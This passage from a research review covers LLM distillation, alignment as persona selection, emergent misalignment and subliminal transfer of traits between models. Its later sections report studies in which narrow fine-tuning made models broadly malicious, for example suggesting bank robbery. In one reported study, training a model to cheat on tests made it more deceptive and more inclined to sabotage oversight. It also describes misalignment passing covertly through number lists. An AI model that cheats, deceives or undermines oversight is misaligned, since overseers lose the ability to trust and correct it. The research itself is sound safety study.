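Tang and Yang also compared how the weights changed. In Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed the last layers most, while learning trees mainly changed early and middle layers. The two kinds of update were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between 0.004 and 0.046 across three models. They take this as evidence that facts and skills use separate parts of the weight space. However, unrelated directions among millions of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the low similarity shows little more than that the updates were unrelated.

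The size of the weight updates is more informative. Reverse KL with the fact teacher changed Qwen3-4B's weights by 2.01 on the paper's measure, compared with 2.64 for forward KL and 0.30 when the teacher was an unchanged copy. The large change under reverse KL is what one would expect if the student had learned part of the tables.

### Facts from 2026

In the same paper, Tang and Yang ran a test with real facts. They trained a teacher from Qwen3-4B-Base on 809 questions and answers about things that became public in 2026, after the base model's training data ended. The teacher then answered 84.55% of those questions correctly. The student's accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64% after on-policy distillation with reverse KL, which used the same questions as prompts.

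Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 new competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. This gain of 13 problems closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher's 43.78%. The student trained with the fact teacher also solved four more problems than before, so the evidence that skill transfers is much weaker here than with the trees.

This form of distillation failed on the factual test, but the KL direction may not have been the cause, because Tang and Yang did not repeat the test with forward KL. If they kept the batch size and number of passes from the main experiment, the student had fewer than 80 updates to learn 809 facts. The teacher may also have provided a poor training signal, because it had memorised question-and-answer pairs and may no longer have recalled the answer when continuing from text the student had generated.

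### A teacher with the article in its prompt

Self-distillation has taught a model new facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, such as the earthquake in Myanmar. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about each article. During training, the student received only a question and wrote a response. The teacher, a running average of the student's recent weights, had the article and the correct answer in its prompt. It gave a probability for every token the student could have written next.

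The strict score in the table below required every detail to be right. Indirect questions depended on the new facts without naming them, for example by asking which countries needed international aid in 2025.

| Method | Strict accuracy | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
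| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Untrained model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

The student therefore answered almost as well from memory as the untrained model did with the article in its context. The poor result for continued pretraining matches the earlier finding that a model learns little from documents that state each fact in only one form.

The loss may explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results and Tang and Yang's. Shenfeld and colleagues define their method with reverse KL and derive its gradient from that, but they write in describing their implementation that "Forward KL yields the best performance". If forward KL produced the 89%, both papers show that forward KL on the student's own text teaches facts. It probably did, since researchers usually report their best version, although the algorithm in the appendix uses the reverse-KL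 gradient. A published comparison of the two directions on the disaster questions would settle the matter.

Even with the same loss, other differences would favour Shenfeld and colleagues' student. Their teacher could read the fact, so it could use the fact however the student began its answer. The answers were also in ordinary language, where a student may already give the right place name or number a fair probability, which reverse KL can then increase. Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights and tried learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. Tang and Yang used LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but their rate was below that whole range.

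The advantage over SFT is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the methods did not receive the same information. SFT used only the questions and answers, while the self-distillation teacher also had the articles. When the teacher's prompt contained the article but not the answer, strict accuracy fell to 75%. With the answer but not the article, it was lower still, below the 80% that SFT achieved with the same information. Much of the gain seems to come from combining the two sources. SFT on a mixture of articles and questions would have been a fairer comparison, especially as such mixtures worked well in other experiments.

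Self-distillation also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by 4 and 7 points. Some students began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

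Their results on skills agree with Tang and Yang's. On a task that required choosing the right software call, training the student on its own responses worked better than distilling the same teacher on fixed text. Training on its own responses used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long.

### The cost of distillation and RL

Distillation is popular mainly because it is cheap. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen's developers trained their smaller models in two stages. The students first imitated responses from larger models, and then matched a larger model's probabilities on their own responses. Thinking Machines reproduces Qwen's comparison of the second stage with RL, starting from the same kind of model:

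| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's responses | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-weight student's AIME score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The student had already imitated 400,000 responses. Thinking Machines extrapolated that SFT alone would need about two million responses and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. The lower figure excludes the computation the teacher uses to write those responses.

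Thinking Machines also trained a base model with RL for 70 updates, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The student reached the same score in fewer than ten updates. Because distillation could also use shorter responses and smaller batches, Thinking Machines estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which tests this claim, notes that Thinking Machines did not report separate GPU-hours or running times for the two methods.

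The saving also depends on having a teacher. In this experiment the RL run produced the teacher, so distillation was fast only because RL had already found what to copy. Thinking Machines describes RL as spending most of its computation on search, and distillation as a shortcut once the search is over.

Another of its experiments trained the student on a single problem, which asked for the limit of an expression with cube roots. After writing 5,120 responses to that problem, the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. One problem cannot contain much of the mathematics needed for the AIME, which suggests that the student picked up a general way of working from the teacher that it could combine with what it already knew.

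### Whether the student needs the teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* that a student that already has most of an ability can improve without a teacher. When the student was a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, a 4-billion-weight teacher gave a negative advantage to 20.4% of its correct final answers and a positive one to 40.8% of its wrong ones. With a 235-billion-weight teacher, the sign was wrong about half the time. Yet training only on the responses with misleading signals worked about as well as ordinary distillation.

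Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They gave the same negative advantage, −0.5, to the 20% of tokens in each response with the lowest probability under the student model. This alone matched distillation from the 4-billion-weight teacher. A refined version, which penalises tokens more strongly where the student is uncertain, raised the average AIME 2024 score from 13.4% to 48.9%, compared with 32.1% for distillation and 34.0% for GRPO.

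The measure of misleading signals is weaker evidence than it appears because it covers only the answer. A teacher may correct the tokens where an argument goes wrong but not the answer that follows from them, as in Thinking Machines' ice cube example.

Most of the 35-point gain without a teacher came here from bringing out an ability the model already had, which doesn't require a teacher. Qwen3 can reason at length before answering, but Ding and Zhang switched this mode off for training. With the mode on, the untrained model already scored 46.6%, almost as much as the trained model scored with it off. The teacher-free method made responses longer and increased the use of words such as "wait". With the reasoning mode on, the trained model scored 52.5%, only 6 points more than the untrained one.

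On the trees, however, Tang and Yang's students tended to work from left to right, and penalising unlikely tokens would probably strengthen that habit. Tang and Yang did not test this, but such a penalty gives the student no information about the correct order.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of teacher matters. The student was a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. It learned nothing from a 7-billion-weight model with the same kind of training, although that model scored much higher. A second teacher, made by applying RL to the student, scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-weight model, but the student closed more than 80% of the gap between its own score and this teacher's.

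In the reverse experiment, the RL-trained model learned from its own earlier version and lost everything it had gained from RL. It fell to the same level when it learned from the 7-billion-weight model, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. A general benefit from suppressing unlikely tokens can't explain why one teacher helps and another does harm. The student seems to copy how a teacher distributes probability, whether or not this improves its answers.

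Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs a way of thinking similar to the student's and must offer "new knowledge", by which they mean abilities from further training rather than facts in the sense used here. Throughout training, 97% to 99% of the probability was on tokens that both models ranked in their top 16. Restricting the loss to these shared tokens worked as well as using all 16 of the student's top tokens. The loss was reverse KL on tokens the student already favoured, so the student had little chance to learn anything else.

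Training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation helped when the two models' reasoning patterns differed too much. This initial training uses the log loss, which can raise the probability of tokens the student rarely generates, and on-policy distillation can then select among them. However, imitating written responses doesn't guarantee that the student learns the teacher's factual knowledge. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for example, recalled medical codes poorly.

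The teacher's advice also became less useful as the student's response got longer. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher.

### Distillation and repeated sampling

Repeated sampling can also test whether students gain new abilities. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight student–teacher pairs before and after on-policy distillation, with up to 1,024 samples per question. Pass@1 rose for all eight, but pass@1,024 fell for three of the four mathematics pairs, much as it often does after RL. One of those three was the pair with which Li and colleagues had their main success. That student's pass@1,024 fell from 87.5% to 85.0%, so its higher average accuracy did not mean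 that it could solve more problems.

As with RL, small losses on very hard problems can lower pass@$K$ more than large gains on easier ones raise it. Ge and colleagues calculate that a small change in a problem's success rate $p$ changes its pass@$K$ by about $K(1-p)^{K-1}$ times as much. For 1,024 samples, this factor is about 370 at a success rate of 0.1% and practically zero at 5%. They also prove that pass@1 can rise while pass@1,024 falls early in training, even if the teacher is better than the student at every problem. In a comparison that included forward KL, several alternative methods showed the same reversal, so the KL direction does not seem to be the main cause.

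Results were more favourable for programming and factual questions, where the gains lasted or grew as the number of samples increased. On factual questions, one student's pass@1 rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%, while its pass@1,024 rose by about 9 percentage points. The student may have learned some facts too weakly to give them often. But Ge and colleagues also found that its responses had become more varied, and more varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one. The small change in pass@1 is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that reverse KL teaches few facts.

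### Facts in the full output probabilities

Under other conditions, distillation can transmit facts that never appear in the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a GPT-2 model to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. A student with the same architecture then trained on some of the sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 labels. They tested it on the remaining sequences, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time:

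| Share of sequences the student trained on | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

No pattern connects the sequences with their labels, so the student can't have worked out the missing labels from the data. The information came from the teacher's weights. Every label the teacher memorised affects its weights, which affect its probabilities for every input.

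A simpler model shows how this works. Suppose a teacher has 1,600 weights and scores each example by a weighted sum of its 1,600 random inputs, with the sign of the score giving a yes-or-no label. It can memorise up to about 3,200 random labels. Suppose it memorises 2,400 and the student receives its exact scores for 1,920 of those examples. Each score gives one linear equation in the 1,600 unknown weights, so the student can calculate the weights exactly and reproduce the other 480 labels without having seen them. If it had only the 1,920 yes-or-no labels, it would have to guess the other 480.

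The effect depends on very small probabilities. Behrens and Zdeborová used a high temperature to flatten the GPT-2 teacher's output, which makes the differences between unlikely labels easier to learn. In smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero reduced accuracy on the hidden examples. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of keeping only a teacher's most likely tokens may remove this information. Distillation that scores only the token the student wrote would give the student even less of it.

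Behrens and Zdeborová used a loss equivalent to forward KL, so their results are compatible with Tang and Yang's. However, Tang and Yang tested whether a student learns facts covered by its training questions, while Behrens and Zdeborová tested facts left out of the training examples. Behavioural traits can also pass from teacher to student through apparently unrelated data.

In the Oskelby example, the student would learn the town's code from the teacher's probabilities for other towns' codes. Nobody has shown this for ordinary facts in a large language model. The GPT-2 experiment used a classifier with 1,000 fixed labels, and the student saw at least a fifth of what the teacher had memorised in that training. A large model has billions of weights and has memorised far more, so a student would probably need a very large number of full output distributions to recover one particular code.

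## Whether trained-in behaviours were already present

A base model can usually show a behavioural trait before any training encourages it. Many researchers go further and think that alignment, the fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and safe, mainly picks out a style the model learned in pretraining.

### Alignment as a choice of style

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples and produced a capable assistant, LIMA. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users.

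Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) review objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert found that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial if training only a model's output layer could bring it out, and found that mathematical reasoning required training more than the output layer.

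Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame the dispute on undefined terms such as "knowledge", and propose measuring the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the measure is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program $P$ can use the model and may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. Unlike excess description length, the measure counts everything needed to adapt the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

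Some of these programs were very short. The three pretrained models in the experiments scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of that size could store about 330 registry codes, but it could hardly teach a model arithmetic. Part of the gain probably came from showing the model how to present its answers.

The best scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits for its best GSM8K score and 25 million for its best score on following instructions, the task closest to LIMA's subject. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed 50 billion bits for its best GSM8K score, about enough to store a new set of weights at 16 bits each. Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the target score, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set.

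After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making pretrained knowledge easier to reach. However, post-training could also have taught the model the information that the longer programs had supplied, especially since the post-training data included the training sets for both tests.

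### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Models that learn far more than their examples contain provide stronger evidence that training selects existing traits. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to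 make money.

The loss of safety training, which might have exposed behaviour already present, cannot be the main reason the model became misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow faults.

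Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. A grading model rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in one field, and o3-mini became misaligned in others. Some of its written reasoning referred to characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". The reward contained no description of such a character, so they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify" and may already be represented in the model.

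### Selecting a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a general explanation. A language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In its strictest form, this makes fine-tuning similar to Bayesian updating:

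$$P(c\mid D)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability the base model gives character $c$, and $P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$ is the probability that this character would give response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. Suppose the base model gives a helpful character a probability of 99.9% and a malicious one 0.1%, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to write each insecure program. Three examples then provide about 10 bits of evidence, enough to make the two characters roughly equally likely. This shift changes the model's answers on every subject.

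The theory explains why the wording of the prompt matters. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same responses are no longer evidence of malice, and Marks and colleagues report that the broad misalignment disappears. After this technique, called inoculation prompting, the model may still show the trait when given the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with such a prompt and found misaligned answers when the same prompt appeared in the test. The rate of misaligned answers was 21.6% after training on another model's responses and 11.6% after training on data closer to the model's own output.

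In some cases, a model can also acquire a behaviour without seeing examples of it, by combining an ability it already has with a new association. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no demonstrations. It could already write German, and it learned the new fact about Pangolin from the paraphrases.

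A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so one might have expected a model trained on it to become a well-meaning but poor programmer. In the example above, suppose the base model also gives a careless programmer a probability of 10%. If the careless and malicious characters are equally likely to write each program, the careless one remains 100 times as likely as the malicious one after any number of examples.

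The reply was that the programs in the dataset contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which points to malice. But by one estimate in the discussion, about a sixth of the examples gave every user full access to a file, a shortcut that careless programmers also take. Without an independent measure of how likely each character is to produce the data, the theory explains results better than it predicts them.

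### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the selected character in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, then compared how active its 2.1 million features were before and after the harmful fine-tuning. For each feature that had become more active, they tested whether strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour.

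Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most important responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others responded to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

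Other laboratories have found similar features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning can also weaken good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active during harmful training, and strengthening them could realign the model.

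The normal assistant appears to have similar origins. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that the main direction of variation among a model's personas runs between the assistant and characters unlike it. According to Marks and colleagues, this direction already exists before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional people.

The steering experiments are the strongest part of this evidence because they brought out the malicious disposition without any training. The disposition was therefore already latent in the original GPT-4o, and fine-tuning changed how readily the model showed it. Naming the features gives weaker evidence. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text represents every change using features that were useful for that text, so it could easily miss something that fine-tuning had built from scratch. Marks and colleagues acknowledge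 a similar bias towards reused features, which may be easier to interpret.

Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misconduct and found that no fine-tuned model's pattern matched the pattern produced by strengthening any single feature. These results fit better with the idea that fine-tuning selects a mixture of traits than with the idea that it selects a complete persona.

### Rival explanations

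Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute emergent misalignment to training for too long. In their experiments, the misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept an average of 93% of the task performance, although with medical data this prevented misalignment in only 67% of cases.

This timing fits poorly with the strict Bayesian version, in which a few examples could change the persona. It does not rule out selection, because a persona may become more active before it affects the answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Tracking the same feature through a single training run would show whether it also becomes more active early in training.

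*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. The researchers induced misalignment, and a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of this rapid recovery depended on the length of the responses. After they equalised the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found little evidence of a stable internal signature. These results weaken claims about how permanent or reversible the change is, but not the finding that narrow training can cause broad misconduct.

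Post-training may also create a mechanism outside the persona. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model trained to keep users engaged could learn a simple new mechanism for switching between personas it had already learned in pretraining.

One experiment suggests that trained preferences extend beyond the Assistant's own words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message in which a user offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and it had to continue the message with the result. In one example, heads meant a question about dice and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Over many variants, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the pretrained version gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Learning to imitate the Assistant more faithfully would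 not by itself change how the model completes a user's report of a coin flip.

### Traits in lists of numbers

The training data in emergent misalignment contain bad behaviour, but a trait can also pass between models through data with no apparent connection to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any response that contained anything other than numbers, then used SFT to train a student on the remaining lists. The student began as the same model as the teacher, but without the trait. After training, it was more likely to choose owls when asked about its favourite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

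Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. Nature Asia reports that the transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as when both were GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes two other controls. Other language models could not identify the trait from the lists, and shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect. The order of the numbers must therefore matter, which rules out a simple code in which certain numbers stand for owls.

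The size of the effect varies greatly with LoRA rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. After training with LoRA, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

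How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The 50.4% figure is for Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing. When tested without a system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time. When the prompt in both stages identified the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion may be too strong for language models in general, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. Failures to reproduce the effect may also reflect how the experiments were set up. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists, tuned the training settings for each model, and found almost complete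 transfer in Llama 3.1 8B.

### A direction in shared weights

Cloud and colleagues isolated the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, an experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes in detail. The network had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to classify digits also changed its extra outputs, because they shared most of the network with the digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher was then trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits, although its training data contained no digit images or labels.

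A short calculation shows why this is possible. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that training has made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that relates weight changes to changes in the outputs the student copies. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step on the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

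$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, unless the change had no effect on the outputs the student copies. Neither result is guaranteed for a student with different initial weights, because those weights may account for most of the difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

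*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the result covers only the first step near the shared starting point, and that later steps may diverge, particularly if the teacher has moved far from that point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasted over many steps in the digit network and contributed to the transfer. The calculation also applies less directly to a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt, because its weights are identical to the student's.

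Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the prompted case. They found that adding one fixed vector to the model's activations reproduces most of the shift caused by a prompt such as "You love cats". Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

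Students also learned random vectors from teachers, but those had no recognisable effect on behaviour. Among 16 animals, a preference transferred best when adding its vector to the untrained model produced that preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never produced the preference, and the preference did not transfer.

The lists therefore contain information about which direction the teacher's activations moved, but the student's existing weights determine what that direction means, so it would mean something else in another model. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vector for a trait made it worse at predicting number lists written by Qwen with the same trait. In the GPT-2 experiment, where full output probabilities revealed memorised labels, the student acquired new associations, whereas the number lists only had to strengthen an existing preference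 for cats.

Hadley and Gultepe provide evidence that the link between a trait and the numbers that transmit it is accidental. They added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. However, noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change in general.

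Hadley and Gultepe's analysis seems to contradict Blank and colleagues' because it found no sign of a fixed vector in students of prompted teachers, although it did in students of steered teachers. The two groups may differ because they measured in different places. Hadley and Gultepe averaged over the tokens of the student's response, while Blank and colleagues measured at the marker just before it. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came from tokens in the system prompt, such as the word "Qwen", so an average over the response could miss it.

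The dependence on LoRA also fits this account. A low-rank adapter has few ways to reproduce the teacher's numbers, and adopting the teacher's vector is one of them. Full fine-tuning can reproduce them in many other ways. Blank and colleagues likewise found that the trait transferred only with low-rank training.

### The same trait through different methods

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with two kinds of distillation. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on one kind of bad response, such as bad medical advice, to make it misaligned, then used it to train a student on harmless prompts. For SFT and off-policy distillation, another model removed any misaligned responses. All three methods used the same prompts and number of updates, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each.

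Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before training, and its teachers did so 83.3% of the time on average. The table shows the students' rates:

| Method | General prompts (1,200) | Mathematics problems (7,500) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Distillation on the teacher's responses, forward KL | 71.5% | 31.8% |

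The general prompts asked for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, so some mildly bad advice may have passed the filter. The mathematics problems offered much less opportunity for bad advice, but the rates still rose to about four times the original.

On general prompts, reverse KL on the student's own text instilled the trait almost as well as forward KL. But in Tang and Yang's experiment, the student learned far fewer of the unknown table entries with reverse KL than with forward KL. Reverse KL works well only on tokens to which the student already assigns reasonable probability, so this result is further evidence that the trait was latent.

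In another test of on-policy distillation, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned responses before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the student's responses, but the final misalignment rate was about the same. The teacher must therefore have changed the student through the scores it gave to harmless text, and not simply by reinforcing bad answers that the student occasionally wrote. A reward for misaligned answers would have had nothing to reinforce after this filtering.

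In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, they also varied the teacher, which scored the text, separately from the model that wrote it. A teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced a rate of 52.8% when it scored text from a model with the same fault, and 51.7% when the text came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With the sports teacher, the rates were 16.4% and 12.8%. The teacher largely determined which faults the student acquired, while the choice of prompts affected how strongly it acquired them.

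Wang and colleagues used o3-mini for RL and GPT-4o for SFT, so their misalignment rates do not show which method is stronger. They found that o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned under RL than the ordinary version, but they saw no such difference with GPT-4o under SFT. They suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training. This makes sense if a safety-trained model writes fewer bad answers for the reward to reinforce.

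The amounts of data in these experiments give some idea of how little training a trait needs, although few of the researchers looked for the minimum:

| Change in behaviour | Method | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an assistant (LIMA) | SFT | 1,000 examples |
| Misalignment from bad health advice | SFT | 6,000 examples, 25% of them wrong |
| Misalignment from insecure code | SFT | 6,000 examples, 75% of them insecure |
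| Removing misalignment caused by insecure code | SFT | 35 updates of four examples each |
| Misalignment from a teacher | Distillation | 1,200 prompts, used repeatedly |
| Preference for an animal through numbers | SFT | 10,000 lists |

Restoring good behaviour took far less data than removing it. Askin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Aligned teachers returned students almost to their original rates under all three methods, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The most likely reason is that the models had already had extensive safety training.

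Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts RL needed, but in principle it could be few. The malicious persona in the earlier example needed about 10 bits of evidence, not much less than the 13.3 bits in Oskelby's registry code, 7304. However, a model already writes some bad advice for a grader to reward, while it almost never writes the correct code.

Training can also strengthen traits that nobody intended to encourage. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature became more active, which suggests that the training partly drew on the same existing character.

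## How far each method moves a model and what is lost

Researchers can also judge how much training puts into a model by measuring how much the model changes. When a model learns a new task, large changes can make it lose abilities it had before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an extreme example in which Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before SFT on nutrition, but only 10.7% afterward.

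### Distance in outputs and in weights

Researchers usually measure the distance between two models' outputs as a KL divergence, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The distance is large if the trained model assigns little probability to responses the base model often produced. Distance in weights can mean the total size of the changes, the share of weights that changed, or the rank of the change.

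A small weight change can alter the outputs greatly. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta_0$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta})\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. Suppose $F$ is 10,000 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Changing the first weight by 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.5, while changing the second by 1 gives only 0.005. The smaller change therefore has 100 times the effect.

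### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting under RL and SFT at equal accuracy on the new task, because RL might forget less only because it learns less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities including general knowledge, programming and instruction following. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the SFT answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for drifting from the base model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

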